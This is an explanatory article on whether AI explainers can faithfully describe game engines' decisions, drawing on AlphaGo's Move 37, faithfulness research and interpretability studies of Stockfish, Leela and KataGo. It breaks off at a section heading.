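# Can One AI System Faithfully Explain Another's Strategy to Non-Experts?

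## The agent, the explainer and the listener

Some AI systems make good decisions that people cannot understand. Researchers have tried using a second AI system to explain in plain words why the first one did what it did. The first system might play chess, control a robot or answer questions. The second is usually a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Much of the evidence on whether this works comes from board games, where programs have outplayed every human for years and a computer can check each move.

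Chess players face this problem daily. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) notes that the World Computer Chess Championships ended in 2024 after fifty years because the organisers saw no research value left in making engines (chess-playing programs) stronger. It also quotes Viswanathan Anand, five times world champion, who told the chess site Lichess in 2026 that people can still disagree with an engine, but "we have lost the ability to explain why".

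### Move 37

The best-known case comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone diagonally against one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players call this a shoulder hit and normally play it closer to the edge, where territory is easier to hold.

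Michael Redmond, the professional player commentating in English, thought someone had relayed the move incorrectly, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a post on the computer science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP. Cade Metz of WIRED collected other reactions from the hotel in an article reposted as *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). One commentator called it "a very strange move" and another thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost five games to AlphaGo the previous October and then joined its makers as an adviser. He said he had never seen a human play such a move, and called it beautiful. Lee left the room and took about fifteen minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and later the match, four games to one.

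Metz could not ask AlphaGo about the move, so he asked David Silver, who had led the work on the program. Silver had understood the move no better than the audience during the game. Afterwards he went back to the control room and looked up the program's calculations. AlphaGo had estimated a one-in-ten-thousand probability that a human would play the move, a figure Google repeated in its statement after the match.

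That number is a forecast of what people would play, not a rating of the move. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and Silver explained that it used such forecasts to guide which moves it considered. It played Move 37 despite the forecast because it also calculated, drawing on millions of games it had played against itself, that the move was likely to succeed.

The commentators judged the move itself, while the control-room screens showed part of the computation that led to it. "Strange" and "beautiful" compare the move with what strong players are used to, and a person can judge both from the board alone. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is better evidence about how AlphaGo decided, but it doesn't give a reason that anyone could repeat. People quickly added explanations that the figure does not establish. Metz wrote that the machine "knew" its move would baffle the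 room. Silver said that AlphaGo had found the move through "introspection and analysis", and Metz left his readers to judge whether introspection was the right word.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has since made a larger claim for move 37. He writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that it proved decisive because the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it about a hundred moves later, which he calls a display of incredible foresight. The evidence for his claim is thin. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, written the day after the game, cited an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, though Lee says in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) that he never felt he was leading. In a comment under the LessWrong post *What was so great about move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a later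 and stronger Go program, reports that modern programs barely change their assessment of the game over the few moves around move 37, and that both players had other options that were about as good. Even if the stone did matter a hundred moves later, that would not show that AlphaGo put it there for that purpose.

A comparison with KataGo shows that two programs can choose the same move and still need different explanations for it. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) found that KataGo would have made one exchange of stones elsewhere and then played AlphaGo's move. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before looking ahead, so its developer describes the move as an intuitive option for the network rather than something uncovered by deep calculation. That description fits KataGo much better than AlphaGo, whose initial probability for the move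 was 2,500 times smaller and had to be outweighed by something later in the computation.

### Three parties

In each of these episodes, an explainer gives a listener an account of a decision made by an AI system, the observed agent. In Seoul the observed agent was AlphaGo. The human explainers were Redmond during the game, Silver after it, and then Fan Hui, who worked through the match with the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) describes the resulting commentaries, which present human analysis alongside the assessments AlphaGo made during play. The listeners were mostly viewers at home, many of whom could not have told who was winning without help.

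In the research, an AI system takes over the explainer's job. The listener is still a non-expert, although experimenters often replace the person with another language model because a model is cheaper to question thousands of times.

Three fields of research bear on how well one AI system can explain another's strategy. In game commentary, researchers train or prompt programs to write about moves in chess and Go. Explainable reinforcement learning deals with agents that have learned by trial and error, in games or in simulated and physical machines, and often explains them using a simpler model that behaves similarly. Automated interpretability uses a language model to describe what the parts of a neural network are doing. Researchers in these fields do not always read each other's work, and they use words such as "explanation" for different things. Cui and colleagues, for example, say that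 most earlier chess commentary mainly sought to justify moves, while they want a description that lets a player carry out the engine's plan.

### The vocabulary of games and networks

AlphaGo's forecast about human moves came from a policy, which is a rule that takes in a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. A barista has something like one for her regulars. When one walks in, she reaches for a cup and could put rough odds on the order before anyone speaks. According to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, AlphaGo's makers trained it on 30 million moves by skilled players until it could predict the next move 57 percent of the time, compared with a previous record of 44 percent.

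A value estimate is a single number for how well things are going, typically the chance of winning from the current position. Betting odds at half-time do the same for a football match. The odds may be very accurate, but they don't show why one side is ahead.

Game-tree search means working through possible moves, the opponent's replies, and the moves that could follow. The number of sequences grows quickly. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so two moves by each side allow roughly one and a half million sequences. Hassabis told Discover that AlphaGo's policy network reduces the number of moves the program looks at, while its value network lets the program stop looking earlier along each sequence. Silver and colleagues (2016), in the paper that introduced AlphaGo, report that even without search, the networks matched the best older programs, which simulated thousands of random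 games to pick a move.

The engine's search produces a main line, the sequence of moves it calculates to be best for both sides. A strategy covers more, because it specifies what the agent does in every situation it could meet. Opponents, especially weak ones, often leave the main line, so a listener who has heard only that line may soon have no guidance.

Chess engines usually give their value estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The unit works like a currency. A better-placed knight and a safer king are different goods, and the engine prices both on one scale. Cui and colleagues convert the price into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess:

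win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An even position gives 50 percent, an advantage of one pawn about 59 percent, and three pawns about 75 percent. The curve then flattens, so going from nine pawns ahead to ten adds only about one percentage point. This matters when describing how bad a mistake was.

Elo ratings measure the strength of players, not positions. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and it changes more when the result is a surprise. Under the standard formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the points. Elo also gives a rough idea of how skilled the listener is. Cui and colleagues tested their descriptions on 30 university students and grouped the 25 who reported a rating into bands of up to 800, 801 to 1300 and 1301 to 2000. All of these students could be called non-experts, but they need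 different explanations.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from reward by trial and error, much as a child learns to ride a bicycle. Google DeepMind says that AlphaGo played different versions of itself thousands of times and learned from its mistakes. The reward in a game depends on the result, so a program can become extremely strong without anything in its training that favours reasons a person would recognise.

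Most of these systems are neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are called activations. They are like hidden, unlabelled columns in a spreadsheet that hold the steps behind the final total. Silver could read AlphaGo's probability for a move because its makers had built the program to output it. They had not built in an output for "influence over the centre", so if the network computes something like that, a researcher has to find it among the activations.

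A language model is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next. The word suggestions on a phone keyboard come from a similar but smaller system. People have written so much about chess that this training makes a model fluent about the game, but it does not give the model access to what a particular engine calculated in a particular position. Cui and colleagues observe that language models are good at producing plausible-looking moves and explanations but far behind a modern engine at exploring the game tree. An explanation is plausible if a listener finds it convincing, whether or not it is right about the agent.

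### Why anyone wants an outside explainer

It would be simplest for the engine to explain itself, but the strongest engines produce moves, scores and search trees rather than language. Cui and colleagues describe the difficulty as finding the right level of detail. A search tree is accurate but very tedious to read. Players' terms for ideas, such as a fork (one piece attacking two others at once) or king safety, are easy to read but don't tell anyone which move to play next. When the researchers wrote out engine strategies for short chess puzzles in a machine-readable format, keeping six possible replies at each of the opponent's turns, some of the files were too long for OpenAI's language model o3 to process at once, and far too long for a person to read.

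People get a lot from engines even without explanations. Anand told Lichess that a player can now take up an unfamiliar opening, follow the engine's suggestions and be "60% of the way". He described the missing part as the detail and the feel for nuance. Human experts can supply some of that, but slowly. Fan Hui and his two colleagues published their commentaries on eight games about six months after the match. AlphaGo was also stronger than any of them, so they had no guarantee that the reasons they gave for its moves were its own.

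An AI explainer would be faster and could serve anyone with a phone. Whether people should trust it depends on whether its account matches the process that produced the decision, which is roughly what researchers mean by a faithful explanation, and whether a non-expert can use it. A full printout of AlphaGo's calculations would be highly faithful but useless to nearly everyone who watched the match. A proverb about playing towards the centre might improve a beginner's game without reflecting how AlphaGo chose move 37.

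The LessWrong poster, a complete newcomer to Go, wanted both. They offered up to $100 for a written explanation of the move and were ready to study it for eight hours. They hoped to be able to look at a set of similar-looking boards, tell where such a move would be a good idea, and say why. KataGo's developer was doubtful, replying that the move rests on a fuzzy overall sense of which positions to prefer and that it would be hard to give an explanation that was "real" and not "merely curiosity-stopping".

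## What makes an explanation faithful

The KataGo developer's remark about "curiosity-stopping" explanations relies on the standard distinction between plausible and faithful explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) contrasts the two, defining a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's decision. The paper is about language software, but one of its examples is close to game commentary. In that example, a program learns from explanations that people have written, then produces similar text to go with another model's decisions. The training never compares the text with the decision process, so a well-written explanation may still be unfaithful.

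Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can cause harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

An explanation can also be grounded (true of the board), correct (it endorses a move that really is good) or useful (the listener plays better afterwards). An invented chess engine helps to distinguish these properties. The engine is playing White, and after both sides have advanced the king's pawn two squares, it moves its queen to h5. The move is poor because Black can defend and then gain time by chasing the queen. The engine chose it because a programming error stops it from counting kings as defenders, so it scored Black's f7 pawn, which only the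 king protects, as free to take. Without the error, it would have brought out a knight.

| Property | A sentence with only that property | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "It went for the pawn on f7, which nothing protects." | This matches the engine's calculation. But the king does protect the pawn, as most listeners can see, and anyone who acts on the sentence loses a queen. |
| Plausible | "The queen on h5 stops Black from castling." | A beginner might well believe this, but it is false and played no part in the choice. |
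| Grounded | "The queen is now on a light square." | True, and irrelevant. |
| Correct | Of Black's reply, knight to c6: "A good move, because it attacks the queen." | The move is good because it protects a pawn. The knight doesn't attack the queen. |
| Useful | "It always brings its knights out before its queen." | The game has just shown the opposite, but a beginner who picks up the habit will play better. |

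The faithful sentence looks like the worst commentary in the table. A faithful explanation of a mistake has to include the mistake, and a commentator who finds a good reason for every move will miss it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject any test of faithfulness that relies on knowing the right answer. They also reject asking people whether an explanation looks faithful, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

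An explanation's usefulness is poor evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that supposedly highlights the words a model relied on. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

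### Agreement and validity

Jacovi and Goldberg challenged the field to formally define faithfulness, and the definition is still unsettled. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy. Sun trained models to score better on one such measure and found that the gains did not reliably carry over to other measures.

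Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, offer a definition that an explanation can clearly fail. Their explanations are lists of scores for how much each part of the input, or each concept inside the model, contributed to the output. Such a list is faithful, for a chosen set of changes to the model or its input, if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict the effect of each change before anyone makes it:

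|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is the error the tester will tolerate. The second condition, validity, is that the changes must be of a kind the model's training prepared it for.

Suppose an explainer attributes 60 centipawns of an engine's estimate to a knight in the centre. A tester moves the knight to an ordinary square elsewhere, and the estimate falls by 55. That is within a tolerance of 10, so the explanation passes. If the estimate had fallen by only 5, the explanation would have failed, even if it sounded sensible. Deleting Black's king would be a poor test, because a network trained on real games has never evaluated such a board, and its output would show only how it handles impossible positions.

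Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. Its training included text with words masked out, so a missing word is a familiar input. Most engines have had no comparable training, so a tester can only make changes that leave a normal position.

An explanation can pass the numerical test and still use the wrong words. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The scores may correctly predict what happens when someone alters the variable, while the label describes only part of what it encodes. They call getting the predictions right causal faithfulness and getting the label right semantic faithfulness. An explainer that writes for beginners needs both, because "king safety" may be a poor name for a quantity that does affect a chess engine's choice.

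Most commentary makes no numerical prediction. "White wants more space" can't be tested until someone specifies which change to the board should lead to a different move. It is fair to ask an explainer to specify this, and doing so also helps with simplification. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should come in degrees, because every explanation leaves something out and a strictly faithful one is a "unicorn". "It went for the pawn on f7" omits the score and the programming slip, but it still correctly implies that the queen would have stayed at home if a black knight had also guarded the pawn. "It likes to attack early" is just as short but doesn't include that prediction.

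### Behaviour, trade-offs and causes

"Matches the decision process" can mean three things, from weakest to strongest: the explanation predicts what the agent does, identifies the trade-offs the agent makes, or identifies the internal causes of the agent's behavior.

An explanation can help people predict an agent's behaviour while misdescribing the trade-offs behind it. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) quotes a chess programmer's remark to the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Cummins then imagines programs with different designs that would fit the remark. One considers its least valuable pieces first and gets to the queen only if no other move scores well. Its scoring rewards aggression, which is hard to achieve in the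 opening, so it gets to the queen too soon. Another tries to control the centre, but good opponents frustrate the plan and it has to bring the queen out to protect the knights. Neither program assigns any value to bringing the queen out early. The remark would still produce a simulatability gain, meaning that a listener would predict the program's moves better after hearing it.

An explanation can describe an engine's trade-offs correctly without identifying their causes. Two chess engines might both give up one pawn, but never two, to get a rook onto an open file. The first contains a bonus for open files worth a pawn and a half. The second has no such bonus, but its search keeps finding that rooks on open files win material later. The statement "It will give up one pawn for an open file" is true of both engines, but a programmer couldn't use it to work out which line of code to change.

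*Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) retells a similar example of Dennett's about two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely model those of a woman called Mary, while Sally produces the same actions through quite a different computational strategy. Anyone predicting their actions can credit all three with the same beliefs and desires.

What an explanation must get right depends on what the listener wants to do with it. A beginner who wants to beat the program with the wandering queen only needs to predict its moves. A beginner who wants to play like an engine needs to understand the trade-offs it makes, because a list of its past moves won't cover new positions. The causes of the engine's behavior matter most to someone who wants to repair it or know whether it will behave the same way in unfamiliar conditions.

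### Two agents in a maze

Two hypothetical agents walk through mazes. One takes the shortest path to a key, while the other follows the left-hand wall until it reaches the key. On every map so far, the shortest path has happened to run along the left-hand wall, so both agents have taken the same steps.

Suppose two agents, a key-seeker and a wall-follower, take the same path through every recorded maze. An explainer watches one of them and writes, "It turned left at the junction because the key was that way." This is true of the key-seeker but false of the wall-follower, which would have turned left even with no key in the maze. The record doesn't show which agent the explainer was watching, and a thousand more maps of the same kind wouldn't either.

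To find out, someone has to move the key. If the key is to the right of the junction, the explainer's sentence predicts a right turn, and only the key-seeking agent makes one. This test may not be valid for an agent that trained only on mazes with the key on the left. Such an agent might blunder on the new map for an unrelated reason, so its failure to turn right would not prove that it had always ignored the key.

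Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on what they call the Model Assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They describe the assumption without endorsing it. The wall-follower is not a counterexample if we consider all possible maps, because on some of them it acts differently from the key-seeker. But in practice a tester can compare the two only on the maps tried so far, where they may act the same.

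A different pair of agents is a counterexample to the Model Assumption. Both always take the shortest path and break ties in the same way, so they make the same moves on every possible map. But one searches outwards from its own position, and the other searches backwards from the key. An explainer that described each search correctly would count as unfaithful under the assumption, because it gave different accounts of agents that behave identically. Only examining the agents' computation could show that the explainer was right.

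### Does an engine have reasons?

A sceptic may object that talk of matching an engine's reasons makes no sense, because the engine has none. The argument runs as follows:

1. A plain-words explanation of a move gives the player's reasons, such as "because the king was exposed".
2. Something can be a player's reason only if the player recognises it as counting in favour of the move.
3. An engine adds, multiplies and compares numbers, and in none of those steps does it recognise an exposed king as a reason for anything.
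4. So an engine has no reasons, and no plain-words explanation of its moves can be faithful.

Dennett replies that people can describe the same machine in several ways, and that describing its arithmetic does not rule out describing its reasons. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a system will do. One can trace the electricity through the machine (the physical stance), follow the program (the design stance), or ask what a rational player with the computer's goals and information would do (the intentional stance). Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player. The prediction is the same whether or not anyone calls the machine's information "beliefs".

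Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, later took the stronger position that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense. For example, we might predict that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows that it would then lose its rook. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, adds that for such a pattern to be real, there must be a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item. By that standard, "it keeps its king sheltered" describes something real about a chess engine if it saves us from listing the moves one by one.

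The reply allows sentences that give reasons, but it may allow too many, since Dennett also attributes beliefs and desires to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only where it connects episodes that otherwise have little in common. A sentence about king safety might qualify if it accounted for a pawn move, a knight's retreat and a refused capture.

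The intentional stance assumes that a system is well designed, so anyone using it explains the system's moves by the reasons a good player would have. Dennett accepts that its predictions fail where the design is weak. We would find a sensible reason for the queen on h5, even though that move came from a programming error. Stich also emphasises that describing a system this way doesn't commit us to any claim about its program. An explanation can therefore fully meet Dennett's standard without identifying any causes.

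Dennett allows that two interpreters could credit the same person with different beliefs and disagree in some of their predictions, with no deeper fact to settle who is right. Inspecting an engine's program, by contrast, can settle what caused a move, though it may not single out one English sentence as the right description.

Cummins offers a way to accept part of the objection. If a program merely executes the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", he would not say that it believes it should do so, any more than a rubber band believes it should stretch when pulled. But the instruction still explains what the program does, so an explainer can faithfully write "its instructions bring the queen out early" without attributing any belief to the program. The sceptic's first premise is therefore the weakest, because an explanation in plain words can describe causes and trade-offs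 without claiming that the engine had reasons in the human sense.

### Confabulation

People have reasons for their decisions but often report the wrong ones. A confabulation is a fluent account of reasons that did not produce the decision, given without intent to deceive.

In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed two pictures at once to a split-brain patient, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. A chicken's claw went to the left half, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene went to the right half. From a set of cards, his right hand then chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His explanation left out the snowy scene, which the speaking half of his brain had not seen. Such patients are rare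 and their brains are unusual, but the experiment is strong evidence because the researchers had supplied the cause of the choice and so knew what it was.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that healthy people explain their choices by judging what would be a plausible cause, not by observing their own mental processes. In its best-known study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet none of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

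Later experimenters secretly swapped what people had chosen. According to *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, people missed the swap in 79.6 percent of cases and explained a choice they had not made. The article disputes the conclusion that people have no access to their decisions, because most participants noticed the swap if an interviewer had first helped them describe their choice in detail.

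Other critics question what the stocking study shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might accurately report what she noticed about the fabric but be unable to detect a statistical tendency across dozens of shoppers. Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the original claims had gone too far, according to the encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion*.

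More recent work measures how accurate each person's self-report is. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people choose between options that differed in several respects, as rental homes do, and then report how they had decided. They fitted computational models to the choices and compared them with the reports. This tests whether people know their own trade-offs, but not what caused the choices in the brain, because the models are based on the choices alone.

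Nisbett and Wilson expected people's self-reports to be accurate when the real influence on a choice was both noticeable and a plausible cause of it. The same should hold for an AI explainer that is given an engine's moves but not its calculations. If the engine castled because its king was in danger, an explanation guessed from chess books will be correct and will look the same as one based on the calculations. The two will differ only when the real cause is one that nobody would guess, such as a miscounted defender on f7.

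## What there is to explain: how chess and Go engines reach a move

An explanation can match an engine's calculations only if words can describe something in them, and how much words can describe depends on the engine. The chess program Stockfish scores millions of positions a second and compares the results. The Go program KataGo and the chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela) examine far fewer positions and rely on a large neural network to judge each one.

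### How Stockfish chooses

Take an invented position in which each side has a king, a rook and four pawns. White's king is on g1, shut in behind its own pawns on f2, g2 and h2. White's rook on a1 could take an undefended pawn on a7, but it also guards the first rank. If it leaves, Black's rook can go from e8 to e1 and give checkmate. Suppose the search covers two moves for White and two replies to each, with scores in centipawns from White's side:

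| White's move | Black's reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn to h3 | Rook to a8, guarding the pawn | +20 |
| Pawn to h3 | King to f8 | +120 |
| Rook takes a7 | Rook to e1 | Checkmate, White loses |
| Rook takes a7 | Pawn to h6 | +150, but the engine never calculates this |

Stockfish scores each move by the Black reply that is worst for White. Pushing the pawn is worth +20 and taking on a7 loses to checkmate, so the engine pushes the pawn. It skips the last row because the capture is already worse than the pawn push, and no other reply can raise the capture's score. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves work without changing the answer.

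The engine's main line is pawn to h3, rook to a8. The checkmate does not appear in this line, but it is why the engine pushed the pawn. If the pawn had started on h3, White's king could have escaped to h2 and the engine would have taken on a7. A commentator who has only the moves and the main line must work out the missing variation, which is easy here because every club player knows this checkmate. But in a real search, the line that rules out the obvious move may be twenty moves long and one of millions.

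Stockfish also skips or shortens lines on a guess that they are unpromising, and this kind of pruning can change the answer. An explanation such as "It rejected the sacrifice because Black could defend" may therefore be false even when Black could defend, since the engine may never have examined the sacrifice. In a series of captures, Stockfish searches further so that it doesn't count the pieces halfway through an exchange.

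The engine scores the position at the end of each line. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) lists the terms that Stockfish 8 added up to get this score, which include material, mobility, king safety, threats and space. Programmers had written each term by hand, so an explainer could look up the king-safety score and be sure of its label. In August 2020 Stockfish's developers introduced a small neural network to do the scoring, which made the engine stronger. They later removed the handwritten terms, which had been the easiest part of the engine to put into words. The network takes in the positions of the pieces and returns one number, with no labels on the steps in between.

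### How Leela and KataGo choose

Leela and KataGo follow the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move, called the prior, and a value estimate. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then builds a tree one position at a time. On each visit it walks down from the current position to a new one, runs the network there, and adds the resulting value to the average of every move on the path. At each fork it takes the move with the highest priority:

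priority = average value + c × prior × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

The constant c controls how much the search explores. The search visits a move if it has done well so far, or if the network favoured it and it has had few visits.

In the rook position, suppose the network gives the capture a prior of 70 percent and the pawn push 30 percent. Suppose it also misses the checkmate and puts White's chances after the capture at 63 percent, equivalent to +150 centipawns. The first visit goes to the capture. The second does too, but the search tries Black's rook on e1, reaches checkmate and scores zero, which halves the capture's average. The third visit goes to the pawn push, which scores 52 percent. Assume that c is 1, untried moves count as even, and later visits keep returning zero for the capture and 52 percent for the pawn push. After ten visits, the pawn push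 has six and the capture has four. The engine plays the move with the most visits, so it pushes the pawn as well.

Both engines avoid the same checkmate, but Leela avoids it because it lowers an average. In a real search, thousands of lines contribute to that average. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move. Often no single line is the reason an engine chose its move.

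The prior can also depend on chance. McGrath and colleagues compared four AlphaZero networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. In a well-known opening, the Ruy Lopez, two of them gave the knight move to f6 a probability of about 90 percent. The other two gave it less than 8 percent and preferred a pawn move. According to chess theory, the two moves are about equally good, so there is no chess reason for one copy to prefer the pawn move.

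### Human concepts inside the networks

McGrath and colleagues used probes to test whether AlphaZero's network computes anything a chess player would recognise. A probe is a simple formula fitted to predict a concept, such as king safety, from a network's activations. They scored positions from human games on Stockfish 8's handwritten terms and on 116 concepts they had programmed themselves. For each concept, they fitted a separate probe at each of the network's 20 main layers, typically using 100,000 positions, and tested it on positions not used for fitting.

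On the scale used for the numerical probes, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Probes for Stockfish's total score passed 0.75 by the tenth layer. Accuracy on whether the opponent threatens checkmate next move rose throughout the network, so the network looks ahead to some extent before any search begins. Accuracy on threats in general peaked early and then fell, perhaps because later layers had used the information and discarded it. Probes for some other concepts, many of them about pawns, never worked well.

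In all twelve positions where the probes' prediction was far too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore this because its search will play out the captures. AlphaZero's network has to take more of it into account. "The engine's assessment of the position" therefore refers to different quantities in the two programs. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports a related difference. Its networks recognise fortresses, set-ups that a weaker side can hold indefinitely, while leading traditional engines struggle to do so.

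Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, ran a similar test in Go using words from human commentary. They collected 9,524 full-size games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, with 458,182 comments. They trained probes on the activations of two networks, one that had learned by imitating human games and another, ELF OpenGo, that had learned by playing itself. The probes predicted whether the comment on a position would contain each of 30 Go terms.

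On their measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Pincer", an attack from the side on a stone near a corner, scored 0.91 in both networks. "Atari", a threat to capture on the next move, scored 0.69 in the imitator and 0.73 in the self-taught network, and "up" scored below 0.6. The two networks' scores were almost perfectly correlated across the words, although only one network had learned from people. Probes for board patterns that a program can detect, such as walls, scored much higher, averaging 0.96 and 0.98.

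The lower scores for words partly reflect how people write. Reviewers rarely point out an atari that both players can see, and they mention things that never happened. High scores also need careful interpretation. "Opponents", which is not a Go term, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words tend to appear alongside particular Go concepts. Similarly, a probe could do well on the technical term "fuseki", which means the opening, just by detecting that the board is nearly empty.

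### Why a readable concept may be unused

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the engine may not use it to choose a move. The same problem arises without a probe in KataGo, whose network has an extra output that predicts which player will own each point on the board. An explainer could easily turn this into "KataGo expects to keep the corner", but Wang and colleagues report that KataGo uses the output only to speed up training, not to choose moves. The activations behind the output might still affect the choice, but the output can't show whether they do.

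Researchers can test whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with language models, erasing information such as parts of speech and measuring the effect on word prediction. It found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to whether the model relied on that property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of such methods, also describes activation patching, which copies activations from one input into the network's run on another. If the output shifts toward what the first input produced, the copied activations carried information the network uses.

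Chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, which changes the position in other ways. Editing the network's activations instead avoids this, but the test is invalid if the edit pushes the network into a state it never reaches in play.

A simpler check is whether the agent acts on the concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, did this for an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex, a game in which players fill cells to connect opposite edges of a board. They built positions that the agent could win only by using a particular pattern, and by the end of training it could win with every helpful pattern they tested. It did worse with dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them, and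 still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests.

Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent had no reason to avoid wasted moves that didn't change the result. A commentator who expects every move to have a purpose would invent one for these moves. The study didn't alter the agent's activations, so it doesn't show that poor internal representations caused the wasted moves.

### Looking ahead without a search

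Leela's network plays well even without search, with a Lichess rating above 2600. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network recognises patterns or works out future moves. The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. This let them test whether the activations for the square where a piece would land later affect the network's choice of move now.

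They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the right answer, then copied the network's activations for one square at a time from its run on the altered board into its run on the original.

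Copying the square of White's second move, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. At the tenth layer, the average drop in the correct first move's chances would take a 50 percent chance down to 13 percent. Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the second move back to the square of the first. A single number controls this link, out of about 1.5 million of its kind. In more than a tenth of puzzles, setting it to zero reduced the correct move's chances by enough to take 50 percent down to 18 percent or less. A probe identified White's second move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

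An explanation such as "It gave up the knight because the rook can then give checkmate" can therefore be faithful even when Leela's network chose the move without any search. The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that the network got right, so it doesn't show that every move involves looking ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position.

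The network can also find the right move but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. Jenner's tests showed the look-ahead working normally in these puzzles. In 68 percent of the puzzles, the network replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

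Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to a preference for safety in the late layers. When they altered the activations to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. With the same change, it solved about a third of the puzzles from a general collection that no layer had solved before, so the change may make the network bolder overall as well as undo the specific override. The full engine usually finds the solution anyway with enough search, so a faithful account of Leela's move must specify whether it describes the network or the engine.

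### Tracing one move

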